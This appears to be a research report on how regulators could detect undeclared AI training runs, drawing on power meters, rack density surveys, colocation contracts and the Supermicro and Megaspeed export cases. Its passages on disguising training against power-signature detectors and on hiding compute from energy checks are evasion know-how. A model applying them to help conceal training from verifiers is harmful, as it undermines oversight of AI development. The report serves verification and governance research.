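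Much of the fine detail is lost before it reaches the building's meter. Power supplies blur changes shorter than about 50 milliseconds, roughly the length of the telltale dip in Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case. Other equipment also adds load. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, attribute 40 to 50 percent of a typical data center's electricity use to cooling, networking and storage. Software can subtract a constant load, but fans and compressors switch on and off on their own cycles.

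Slow readings make classification even harder. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses 30 readings, taken over 30 seconds, for each result. An ordinary 15-minute meter takes seven and a half hours to collect 30 readings, and its averages hide the swings in power use.

In one respect, though, training is easier to detect from a building's power use than from a single chip's. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power of a lone A100, which has no other chips to wait for, changed by only about 0.4 percent during each training step. In their simulated data center, which adapts Ko and Zhu's model, power changed by about 30 percent.

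Their detector looks for this swing in five minutes of readings at a time. It cuts the readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and searches for a strong frequency that drifts slowly, as the pace of real training does. The score is

V = (1/N) max [Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|],

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the frequency chosen in frame j (in steps of 1/16 hertz), and L is the logarithm of how far that frequency stands out from the typical level in its frame. The second sum penalizes jumps, so random noise scores poorly even if some frequency is strong in every frame.

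The detector caught at least 96 percent of windows with undisguised training, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of simulated windows without the main training run. Kimpson and colleagues then tested whole days by combining each day's windows. In 2,000 simulated days without hidden training, the daily test raised three false alarms, or 0.15 percent. It caught 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise they found. That disguise required 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model.

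These results depend on the simulation's assumptions that the main training run accounts for 90 percent of the computing load and that cooling and other overhead stay constant. Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of inference, which determines the false-alarm rate, and have not checked it against measured power. They plan a study with a real external meter but do not yet have the equipment.

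A verifier could instead ignore the pattern and check whether a site used more energy than its declared work required. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that this check reveals little by itself. A chip's power is P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is overhead. The meter measures only P, while r varies with the data, the number format and the voltage. Using measurements on A100 chips, the paper calculates that a site could, in the worst case, hide work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity without the energy reading revealing it. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format.) If the verifier can rerun the declared work and knows how the chips were operating, the maximum hidden work falls to about 6 percent. An energy check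 is therefore useful mainly at sites that cooperate.

| Experiment | Point of measurement | Readings per second | Data | Result | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip sensors | 1 | 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of windows |
| Tang and colleagues | Chip sensors | 9 | 3,430 jobs | 93% accuracy in naming the network | None measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Cable of one chip | 10 million | 930 recordings | 97% accuracy | Not separate from the 3% of total errors |
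| Kimpson | Cable of one chip | 200,000 | 62 runs | At least 99.9% of training windows | 0.6% of text-generation windows |
| Copos and Peisert | Feed of one rack | 120 | 600 runs of single programs | Up to 90% precision for most programs alone | No test for training |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building meter | 20 | 200 traces per class | At least 96% of training windows | 1% of windows, by choice of threshold |

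*The results of Rahman and Tajdari and of Kimpson include disguised training. The others do not.*

### False alarms among thousands of buildings

None of these experiments justifies a particular false-positive rate for a search across thousands of buildings. Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06 percent applies to 30 seconds of data from a chip or a small group of chips. A day has 2,880 such windows, so a building test with the same rate would produce about 88 false flags a day at every site with no AI training. A verifier would have to combine the windows, which would cancel random errors but not errors caused by the workload itself, such as the prompt processing that one classifier always labeled as training.

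The false-positive rate for a search therefore depends on how many innocent sites run something that resembles training. Rahman and Tajdari's data include fewer than 60 kinds of non-training work. Even if each came from a different site and the classifier made no mistakes, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 5 percent, because zero errors in n independent trials are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with an error rate of up to about 3/n.

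Kimpson and colleagues' 0.15 percent comes from many more simulated sites, but all of them use the same model of inference. In a separate simulation, they tested five loads that have a rhythm similar to training but do not train a model, including a repeating non-AI calculation, a power controller and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Every decision rule they tried flagged each of the five at least 97 percent of the time. They warn that large batches of offline inference may have a similar rhythm. Nobody has tried the detector on a factory with repeating machinery.

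A verifier might assume a rate of 5 percent for planning, but this would be a guess about real buildings, and the rate among factories could be much higher. A regulator could measure this rate by recording the power use of a random sample of sites and inspecting each one to see what it runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the classification as trivial when inspectors can read the code.

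If the detector flagged none of 300 innocent sites, the regulator could be fairly confident that the false-positive rate was below 1 percent. Showing that it was below 0.1 percent would take 3,000 sites. With 100 portable recorders and two days at each site, recording would take six days for 300 sites and two months for 3,000, though the inspections would probably take longer.

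## Industry surveys of rack power density

A current AI rack draws more than ten times as much power as a typical server cabinet, so rack density gives a verifier who can see inside a building or read its plans a clue that is not available from the electricity meter. In 2026, about one data center in eight had at least one rack drawing 50 kilowatts (kW) or more. That share is rising as businesses install AI hardware for their own use. Operators can also spread AI servers across ordinary racks, which takes more floor space.

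### Why AI servers raise the density

Rack power density is the power drawn by the equipment in one server cabinet, or rack. A rack of 16 to 32 new mainstream servers draws about 10 kW, and a single server with eight H100 chips draws as much. Kleyman (2026), in *The Data Center Density Dilemma*, puts the eight-chip server at 10 kW or more, which agrees with Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1,300 watts per chip.

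Newer chips use more power and sit closer together. According to Network World (2026), Nvidia's top chip drew 400 watts in 2020, and the B200 draws 1,000. A GB200 rack connects 72 chips over short, very fast links and draws 120 to 130 kW. Kleyman reports that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra rack, due in the second half of 2027, will draw nearly 600 kW. A site would need only nine of these racks to reach 5 MW of IT load.

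Designers of air-cooled rooms usually plan for 8 to 12 kW per rack. Better airflow allows higher densities, but Kleyman writes that air cooling becomes difficult beyond 40 to 50 kW, so the densest racks need liquid piped to the equipment. Operators have little reason to install such racks unless their hardware requires it. Uptime Institute's *Lower density brings server efficiency and cooling gains* (2026) explains that packing servers more tightly saves money at first because the building can be smaller, but the savings diminish above 20 to 25 kW per rack.

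### What operators report

Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, surveys data center owners and operators every year. It asks for the most common and the highest rack power density at each respondent's site. The latest results are in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), which is based on responses from 801 owners and operators. Nearly 680 of them answered the density questions.

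| Year | Average of sites' most common density | Same, without high-density sites | Sites with any rack of 30 kW or more | Sites with any rack of 50 kW or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | 13% | 6% |
| 2024 | 8.3 kW | 6.8 kW | 17% | 8% |
| 2025 | 9 kW | 7.5 kW | 19% | 9% |
| 2026 | 11 kW | 7.8 kW | 24% | 13% |

*High-density sites are those where the most common density is 30 kW or more.*

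Average rack density passed 11 kW in 2026, mainly because of a few very dense sites. About 6 percent of respondents work at a site where 30 kW or more is typical. If the other sites average 7.8 kW, these dense sites must average around 60 kW. Density has barely changed at the other sites, and 4 to 5 kW is still the most common answer.

Uptime has not published a separate share for racks above 100 kW, but Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) called them rare in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025*. In 2026, 13 percent of sites have any rack of 50 kW or more, so at most 13 percent have one above 100 kW, and the share is probably far lower.

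AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, reports much higher averages of 16 kW per rack in 2025 and 27 kW in 2026. If ordinary sites average 8 kW, about one site in six would have to be full of 120 kW racks to bring the overall average to 27 kW, but only 3 percent of Uptime's respondents report a typical density of 50 kW or more. Some of AFCOM's respondents may have given their highest or planned density instead of their actual average. Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* (2026), a blog post from an equipment vendor, says that AFCOM's members mostly run traditional data centers, which makes 27 kW even harder to explain.

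AFCOM's earlier figures also suggest that its results depend heavily on who responds. AFCOM's average was 8.2 kW per rack for 2020, according to Data Center Frontier's *Rack Density Keeps Rising at Enterprise Data Centers*, and 7 kW for 2021, according to Upsite. Actual density is unlikely to have fallen that much in a year. AFCOM's *State of the Data Center 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) was announced without a sample size, so Uptime's figures are the better basis for a verifier's estimates.

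### Who answers

Both surveys rely on volunteers rather than random samples. Kleyman (2025), in *From The Desk of Bill Kleyman*, announced AFCOM's as an open invitation to the data center community. Uptime's respondents describe the site they work in or know best, so a large site with many employees could appear more than once, while a server hall that nobody runs full-time is unlikely to appear. An operator hiding a training run would have no reason to respond.

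Large sites are much more common in the sample for Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) than in the EU register. In the survey, 24 percent of respondents' sites have at least 30 MW of IT capacity, while only 8 percent of sites in the register have more than 10 MW. The survey probably underrepresents the largest AI campuses, because only 6 percent of its respondents work for cloud or hosting companies, but those campuses matter less to a search for sites of 1 to 20 MW.

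The mix of respondents also changes from year to year. Enterprise data centers made up 46 percent of the 2025 sample, according to Uptime Institute's *Data Center Density and Public Cloud Survey Results* (2025), and 53 percent of the 2026 sample, while colocation providers fell from 29 to 21 percent. The share of sites with a rack of 50 kW or more rose from 9 to 13 percent. Chance alone would not usually produce a rise that large in samples of this size, but the change in respondents could account for part of it.

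### How rare high density is at 1 to 20 MW

The published results do not break density down by site size, but they limit how common dense racks can be at smaller sites. Sites below 30 MW make up 76 percent of the sample. Even if all the sites with a 50 kW rack (13 percent of the sample) were below 30 MW, only 17 percent of these smaller sites would have one. If larger sites are twice as likely to have such racks, the share among smaller sites is about 10 percent. A regulator could replace this guess with survey data by subscribing to Uptime Institute's *2026 Global Data Center Survey [Results and Crosstabs]* (2026), which includes results by data center size.

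If 10 percent of the EU's estimated 890 to 1,350 data centers of 1 to 20 MW had at least one rack of 50 kW or more, that would be about 90 to 135 sites, including about 25 to 30 in Germany, which is a manageable number to inspect.

Many of these sites would have one or two dense racks among hundreds of ordinary ones, whereas a site devoted to training on current hardware would have almost only dense racks. In the survey, 3 percent of respondents reported a typical density of at least 50 kW. That share of EU sites is roughly 30 to 40, and the true number is probably lower because the survey overrepresents large sites. Density is therefore a much better filter if the verifier can learn about all the racks in a room and not only the densest one.

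A threshold of 30 kW would work less well. Donnellan and colleagues report that ordinary applications, such as databases and business software, are still the main reason for dense racks below 50 kW, while scientific computing and AI training are the main reasons above 50 kW. A 10 kW threshold would be useless, because three-quarters of sites already have a rack that draws as much as one eight-chip H100 server. Two such servers reach the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

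The filter is also becoming less useful as more sites pass it. The share of sites with a rack of 50 kW or more will reach 25 percent in 2029 if it keeps rising by four points a year, or exceed a third if it keeps growing by about 40 percent a year.

Inference is an important cause of this growth. The share of Uptime's respondents who named generative AI inference as a reason for their densest racks rose from 14 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, while the share who named training hardly changed (20 and 21 percent). In early 2025, 32 percent of the operators Uptime surveyed about AI infrastructure ran AI inference, and another 45 percent planned to (Uptime Institute, 2025).

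By the end of that year, 63 percent of 985 IT decision-makers said their data centers already supported AI applications, according to *Data center infrastructure is rapidly evolving to meet AI workload demands* (Liu, 2026). A data center can support AI applications without running them, so the two surveys do not show that use doubled within a year.

It is uncertain how dense this new equipment will be. *AI uncertainty*, an Uptime opinion piece from October 2025 (Lawrence, 2025), found operators increasingly hesitant to commit to liquid-cooled racks on a large scale. Some expected inference to need the same chips as training, while others thought ordinary processors or specialized inference chips would handle most of it. If the second group is right, high density will stay unusual at small sites for longer.

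### Power per square meter

The EU register records installed IT power and the floor area of computer rooms, but not racks. The medians, 1,287 kW and 1,593 square meters (m²), give a rough ratio of 0.8 kW/m².

A tightly planned room could easily have a higher power density. If each 8 kW rack takes up 3 m², including its share of the aisles, the room has 2.7 kW/m², more than three times the register's ratio. Registered rooms probably contain a lot of empty floor, half-filled racks, and storage or network equipment that uses little power.

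The European Commission's study team treated power densities from 0.02 to 200 kW/m² as realistic and still found 80 potentially unreliable entries, most of them zero or implausibly low. The upper limit is useful for finding gross errors but not unusual sites, since even a room full of 120 kW racks would fall well below it. A regulator looking for AI hardware would need a much lower limit, perhaps 10 kW/m².

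Still, floor area is one of the register's more complete fields. Almost 99 percent of sites supplied it, and 94 percent gave a usable figure for installed power, so an authority with access to individual entries could calculate this ratio for most registered sites today.

### A 5 MW load in two rooms

Suppose a site's computers draw 5 MW. At 8 kW per rack they need 625 racks, and at 120 kW they need 42. The floor area depends on the layout. The table uses 3 m² for an ordinary rack and 5 m² for a dense one, to leave room for cooling equipment beside it.

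| | 8 kW per rack | 120 kW per rack |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 625 | 42 |
| Computer room | 1,875 m² | 210 m² |
| Power per square meter | 2.7 kW | 24 kW |

*The floor areas per rack are assumptions chosen for illustration.*

The denser room in the table is smaller than a tennis court, and the other would cover about seven courts. At the register's ratio of 0.8 kW/m², the same 5 MW load would need about 6,200 m². Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate for AI chips, scaled down to 5 MW, is 1,000 m², which is between the sizes of the two rooms.

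The difference would be harder to see from outside, because both rooms give off 5 MW of heat and need similar amounts of electrical equipment and outdoor cooling. A dense room could also be one corner of a large warehouse. A satellite image shows the building's roof, so it cannot establish the rack power density inside.

The low-density room could also hold AI hardware. Parshall estimates that eight H100s in normal use draw about 8 kW, so each of the 625 racks could hold one eight-GPU server, for a total of 5,000 H100s. The average density would be the same as at an ordinary business data center, but the racks' wiring and cooling would sometimes have to handle more than 8 kW.

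Many AI installations have densities closer to this than to 120 kW. When Uptime asked operators in early 2025 about the average density of their AI racks, no density band received more than 27 percent of the answers for either training or inference. The top band was over 50 kW, so at least 73 percent reported 50 kW or less. Only about 70 operators answered each question, and most were probably running small projects. But Lawrence also found that most sites with AI chips cooled them with air, and that air cooling would work for many of Nvidia's future products.

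Liu's survey partly agrees with Lawrence's finding that most data centers had little or no liquid cooling. Of the respondents with AI workloads, 44 percent used air cooling, but 49 percent said they used two-phase immersion, in which servers sit in a bath of fluid that boils as it absorbs heat. The 49 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Lawrence's finding and suggests that some respondents overstated what they had installed.

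By the first section's figures, older H100 servers provide about 40 percent less computing per megawatt than GB200 racks, a loss that a well-funded operator may tolerate. A verifier who found only ordinary rack densities at a site could rule out a room full of current 72-chip racks, but could not rule out training.

### AI hardware and AI training

High rack density is evidence of what equipment a site has, but it doesn't show whether that equipment is being used for training. The same servers can train a model one day and answer users' questions the next. In a survey by Uptime Institute (2025), 71 percent of the 41 operators that did both training and inference said they used the same infrastructure for both.

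Lawful training is common too. In the same survey, 30 percent of operators said they trained AI models, and 46 percent planned to. Uptime Institute's *No single hosting model dominates AI training* (2026) reports that more operators now train models and that they use several types of facility. Much of this training must be small, since 28 percent of those who trained on their own or colocation sites used clusters of standard servers without AI chips. So even proof that a dense rack was training a model would not show that the run exceeded a legal threshold. The verifier would also need to know how many chips the run used and for how long.

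Rack density is more useful when it contradicts what an operator has declared. If a company registers a 5 MW site for office software but has 42 liquid-cooled racks there, it would need to explain them. The same racks could be ordinary for a company that openly offers AI inference, so a verifier would have to examine the workloads themselves.

### Who can see the density

A site operator can measure each rack's power with meters in its power strips or circuits. A colocation operator may know a tenant's power use but not be free to enter the tenant's room. The electric utility usually sees only the site's total power use.

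An inspector who is allowed inside can count the racks and compare the number with the site's IT load. Coolant pipes and heavy power connections also make dense racks conspicuous. If the densities are ordinary, the inspector can open some cabinets and look for AI servers. An eight-chip server is much larger than a standard one and easy to identify by its model number, so spreading the servers out would not hide them from someone in the room.

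Local authorities have some of the same information in their permit files. Electrical plans show the capacity of transformers, switchboards and circuits, and building plans show the size of the room they serve. A 5 MW supply to a 210 m² room suggests very dense racks. Applications for plumbing or mechanical work may include coolant pipes and pumps, and fire authorities may have records of large batteries, fuel tanks and fire-suppression systems.

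These files describe the load a building was designed to carry, which may be more than it uses. Many separate offices hold them, and permit rules differ from place to place. A server hall that replaces ordinary servers with air-cooled AI servers might need no new permit if its wiring and cooling are sufficient. A foreign verifier could consult only the public files, unless a treaty gave it access to the rest.

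Permits for high-density rooms are probably not rare either. In 2026, 52 percent of Uptime's respondents said their site had built or upgraded space for high-density equipment in the past year, and about 70 percent planned to do so in the next. But only 24 percent had any rack of 30 kW or more, so over half of the sites that did such work had no rack that dense. Operators may be preparing for equipment they have not bought, or calling 15 kW "high density". A regulator should therefore search permits for the planned power of each room rather than for the words "high density" or "AI".

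## Contracts, inspections and court cases: what colocation operators know about their tenants

A colocation operator nearly always knows its customer's name and how much power the customer uses, but it rarely knows what the computers are doing unless it owns them. As of the end of 2026, neither the United States nor the EU appears to require operators to find out. In one recent case, an operator with an 18 MW tenant moved to end the contract only after the US government had put the tenant on a public blacklist.

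### Three kinds of host

Three kinds of business house computing for others. A wholesale landlord leases a whole hall or building to one tenant, which installs its own servers. A retail colocation operator rents out cabinets or caged areas, so dozens of tenants may share a hall. A cloud provider owns the servers and rents out their use. One company can do more than one of these, and cloud providers often lease from wholesale landlords.

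The EU register has separate categories for colocation sites and "co-hosting" sites, where the operator supplies the servers. Of the 230 German sites that stated their type in the first round, 99 were colocation, 36 co-hosting and 95 enterprise data centers, according to the European Commission's study. A regulator could question a host as well as the user at the colocation and co-hosting sites, which make up about 59 percent of the 230.

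| | Wholesale landlord | Retail colocation operator | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Tenant and any guarantor | Tenant, but not always the tenant's own customers | Account holder and payer |
| Contracted power | For the hall | For each circuit | Customer rents chips, not power |
| Metered power | For the hall | Often for each circuit or cabinet | For each server |
| Rack density | Design limit | Measured or easily calculated | Chosen by the provider |
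| Cooling needs | Agreed before the tenant moves in | Agreed for unusual racks | Chosen by the provider |
| Deliveries | Trucks at the loading dock | Individual shipments | None from the customer |
| Network links | Cables entering the building | Each cable the operator installs | Links and traffic volume |
| Visits | People entering the building | Named visitors to each cage | None |
| Workload | Nothing direct | Nothing direct | Type and number of chips, hours and how busy they are |

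*Typical arrangements. Contracts differ, and some landlords leave security and deliveries to the tenant.*

Wholesale leases in American securities filings typically state how much power the landlord reserves for the tenant and limit the space to computer equipment. They also let the landlord enter after giving notice and restrict subletting. The landlord usually passes on the cost of electricity, so it has meter readings for the hall. It would also know about racks dense enough to need liquid cooling, because the tenant generally has to arrange the pipes with whoever runs the chillers. But a tenant with air-cooled AI servers in ordinary racks might never need to tell the landlord about them.

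A retail operator sees more of the daily visits and deliveries. Equinix, one of the largest, has customers book both through an online portal. A version of its American master agreement included in securities filings requires each customer to keep a list of people allowed to enter. It also lets the customer sublicense its space while remaining responsible for the sublicensees, so Equinix may have no contract with the company whose servers are there.

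Retail operators also sell cross-connects, the cables that link a tenant to a network carrier or another tenant. Operators' records of these connections show who is connected to whom, but usually not how much data passes through. Many operators also offer "remote hands", a service in which their own technicians install and repair tenants' equipment. A technician who replaces a part in an eight-chip AI server will almost certainly recognize it as one.

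A cloud provider knows which chips each customer uses and for how long, because it bills for them, but its contracts limit what else it can look at. In its customer agreement, Amazon Web Services promises not to access customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law. Google and Microsoft forbid customers to mine cryptocurrency without approval, and Google offers a tool that scans the memory of rented machines for mining software. A similar rule against undeclared training would fit into existing contracts, though training is also a large part of what these companies sell.

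### Tenants' equipment in the EU register

For the European register, most sites could supply their floor area and installed power, but server capacity was much harder to report. The Commission's study found that many colocation operators did not have the figures for equipment their clients control, or could not disclose them.

Colocation contracts make the customer responsible for the servers. The operator has to know how many kilowatts a cabinet draws in order to bill correctly and avoid overloading a circuit, but it doesn't need to know whether the servers inside contain ordinary processors or AI chips. Even if it does know, it may have promised to keep the customer's affairs confidential.

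The EU's reporting rules let colocation operators estimate server and storage capacity in the first two rounds, due in September 2024 and May 2025, if they could not get the necessary information. That option has expired, so operators should have needed real figures from their tenants for the May 2026 round. This is the closest current EU law comes to requiring operators to ask tenants what equipment they have. It would help a verifier more if the measure of server capacity covered graphics processors properly.

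The directive also exempts trade secrets and confidential business information from publication, so a national authority can receive figures that a foreign verifier never sees.

### The case for hosts as informants

Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, make the fullest case for involving the companies that supply computing. In the four roles they describe, these companies would protect AI systems from theft and attack, keep records for regulators, verify what customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can determine a workload's type and how much computing it has used, largely from non-confidential information they already have.

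The amount is a matter of multiplication. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the chips average 40 percent of that, the total is

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

more than three times the limit at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run. A cloud provider has the first and last numbers on its invoices and can estimate utilization from its monitoring systems. It would still have to establish that the work was training.

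A colocation landlord would know only that the tenant's IT load had been about 1 MW for 100 days. That is enough power for the same training run or for a bank's databases. The landlord could use the load to estimate the most computing the tenant could have done, and the argument in *Governing Through the Cloud* applies only partly to such a host.

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that providers check the identity of anyone renting more than a set amount of advanced computing, much as banks check account holders, and report high-risk customers to the government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, which would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

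A simpler duty could require landlords to report the name, address and start date of every tenant with at least 1 MW of contracted IT power. The sites in the EU register have a total of 6.4 GW of installed power, so they could have at most 6,400 such tenants. The real number is probably far lower, since large cloud campuses and enterprise data centers account for much of that power. National regulators could manage a list of this length.

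The main benefit would come from combining landlords' reports. If a training run were split among a hundred 1 MW sites, each landlord might see one unremarkable customer that pays on time. A regulator with all the reports could look for tenants that share a guarantor, a bank account or a server supplier, and then compare their meter readings.

Landlords can also help to check where chips have gone. In May 2025 the Commerce Department published a list of warning signs to help companies avoid supplying smugglers. The signs include customers who began buying advanced chips only after the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, customers whose final delivery address is unknown, and customers who cannot confirm that their data center has the power, cooling or space to run the servers they are buying. A landlord can help with the last of these because the lease states how much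 power the tenant has, while the seller may have only the buyer's word.

### Confidentiality, resale and private buildings

Hosts have commercial reasons to say little. Tenants pay partly for discretion, and a host that reports an innocent customer may lose the customer and face a lawsuit. Confidentiality clauses usually allow legally required disclosures, so a legal duty to report suspicions would protect hosts better than a voluntary scheme. Customers might respond to such a duty by moving to countries without one, which is one reason Heim and colleagues think oversight has to become international.

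Resale is a harder problem. A landlord may lease a hall to a cloud company, which rents servers to a reseller, which sells computing time to a fourth company. Each company checks the one it deals with directly. A newly registered company with a real address and a funded bank account would pass most identity checks, whoever controls it. In March 2025 the US Treasury also made owners harder to trace by exempting domestic companies from reporting their owners to a federal register.

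The Commerce Department's proposed rule would not have solved this problem for a domestic regulator. It covered foreign customers, but a foreign group could appear as an American customer through an American subsidiary. The rule was also written for companies that supply computing resources, and does not seem to cover a landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling.

Enterprise data centers have no host. The regulator can still question the utility, the builders and the companies that service the chillers, but none of them has a tenant agreement on file. Hosts are also less useful when a foreign verifier suspects their government, because the government can tell them what to say.

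### Duties in force at the end of 2026

| Measure | Whom it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on dealing in illegally exported goods | Anyone who knowingly stores, uses or services them | In force |
| US Entity List | Suppliers of American goods, software and technology to listed companies | In force |
| US warning signs for chip diversion | Companies dealing in advanced chips | Guidance, issued in May 2025 |
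| US identity checks on foreign cloud customers | American cloud companies and their resellers | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never made final |
| EU data center reporting | Operators of sites with at least 500 kW of installed IT power | In force |
| Malaysian advice on blacklisted tenants | Malaysian data center operators | Advice, issued in November 2026 |

The first measure gives hosts the strongest legal reason to watch for violations. US export rules prohibit storing or servicing an item with knowledge that it was exported illegally, and they can apply to American chips in a foreign building. "Knowledge" includes awareness that an illegal export is highly probable, and regulators can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. A host that ignored several of the 2025 warning signs would therefore find it harder to plead ignorance, even though the list is only guidance.

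These export rules concern where chips go and who gets them. If an American company bought its chips lawfully and used them for a training run that a future treaty prohibited, its landlord would have no export violation to notice. The EU's AI Act does cover training. It requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it places no matching duty on the companies that lease out the data halls.

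### The Supermicro case

Two American export-control cases give some idea of what suppliers, inspectors and hosts notice in practice. Both concern chips that allegedly went to China rather than hidden training. By early December 2026, one defendant had pleaded guilty and the other charges were unproven.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. One of the three, a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

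On December 8, prosecutors widened the case by charging Shuwei Shao with conspiring with Liaw and another original defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers, and coordinated shipment to China. AFP's *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam* adds that the alleged conspirators deceived US inspectors about which servers were still on site.

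If that allegation is true, a visual inspection was not enough, and electricity use would have been a useful second check. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $2.5 billion would buy 80,000 chips. At 1,300 watts each, they would draw 104 MW. The actual mix of servers was surely different, but any equipment worth that much would need a great deal of power. An inspector who finds a hall full of servers can ask the landlord for the meter reading, or ask the tenant to switch the machines on.

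Low electricity use would justify a second visit, with a list of serial numbers and permission to open the machines. It would not prove that servers were missing, because buyers sometimes store new equipment while they wait for power or network connections.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. The US government has been investigating since May 2024 whether Megaspeed passed chips to Chinese customers (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). In May 2025 the government asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

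Nvidia's own compliance staff also visited. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that Megaspeed was "unwilling" to let them inspect certain boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a list of customers Nvidia would not ship to, a decision Huang dated to July 2025. However, *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Nvidia's statement that it stopped selling to the company in June.

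Nvidia's staff had noticed a refusal, which is weaker evidence than a missing chip because the boxes could have held another customer's equipment or something unrelated to AI. But a refusal is easy to recognize and record, and Nvidia treated it as sufficient reason to stop sales. A treaty could make refusal itself a violation, so that inspectors would not have to prove what was inside.

Huang had been more reassuring five weeks before his testimony. ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026) quotes him as saying of Megaspeed, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one." Both statements could be literally true if the count covered only installed chips and the boxes held others. Huang also testified that he had learned only that week why Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off. A verifier should therefore ask for the inspectors' own report,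 including what they could not examine, and compare the count with the number of chips the company bought.

Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips after Nvidia decided to cut off direct sales, according to Bloomberg findings described by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Nvidia usually sells chips to server makers, which sell finished machines to companies like Megaspeed, so a ban works only if sellers further along the chain follow it. Huang told the senators that diversion was hard to control because it probably involved Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*.

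At H100 prices, $787 million would buy about 25,000 chips, which would need roughly 33 MW of power. A regulator with customs records could compare that figure with the power Megaspeed had under contract at all its sites. Only Megaspeed and its landlords would have the complete contracts.

One publicly known landlord is DayOne, a data center company based in Singapore. It rented 18 MW of capacity to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to Bloomberg's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026). If Speedmatrix filled that capacity with GB200 racks, it would have about 22,500 H100-equivalents. At the speeds the draft treaty assumes, these would pass the proposed 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about twelve hours. If Speedmatrix used H100 servers instead, passing the limit would take about twenty hours.

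DayOne began telling its lenders on November 24, 2026, that it was ending the contract, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). The Commerce Department had just put Megaspeed and six affiliates, including Speedmatrix, on its Entity List. American companies need a license to supply anyone on the list, and the government usually denies applications. DayOne was also considering a US stock market listing, which gave it another reason to act quickly.

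Nobody has publicly accused DayOne of wrongdoing, and there is no public sign that it noticed anything unusual in the hall. Malaysiakini describes Megaspeed as one of many Southeast Asian companies that offer Chinese clients remote use of Nvidia hardware, a business that US authorities are trying to restrict. A landlord there would expect such a tenant to have a hall full of AI servers, so the chips alone gave little reason for suspicion.

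Once the government had published names, operators could check their tenants against them, which is far easier than judging what the tenants' machines do. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies. The list has to include affiliates, however, because DayOne's tenant was Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix, which a search for "Megaspeed" alone could have missed.

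Such a delay would be a serious problem in a search for hidden training. The US blacklisted Megaspeed about thirty months after it began investigating and about sixteen months after Nvidia decided to stop sales. A 100-day training run could finish at least four times in either period. Some of the delay was political. According to Stanciuc, four government departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. MIRI's draft treaty would need hosts, suppliers and regulators to share such information within days.

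### Staff and contractors

People who work at a site can report things that its meter and lease would not show. Spreading the same load across more sites increases the number of these people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sick leave. Five 20 MW sites with four people always on duty at each would need about 100 employees, while a hundred 1 MW sites with one person always on duty at each would need about 500.

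If each of N people independently has a probability p of reporting the run, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 10 percent for 100 people and 39 percent for 500. If p is 1 percent, the chances rise to about 63 and 99 percent, respectively.

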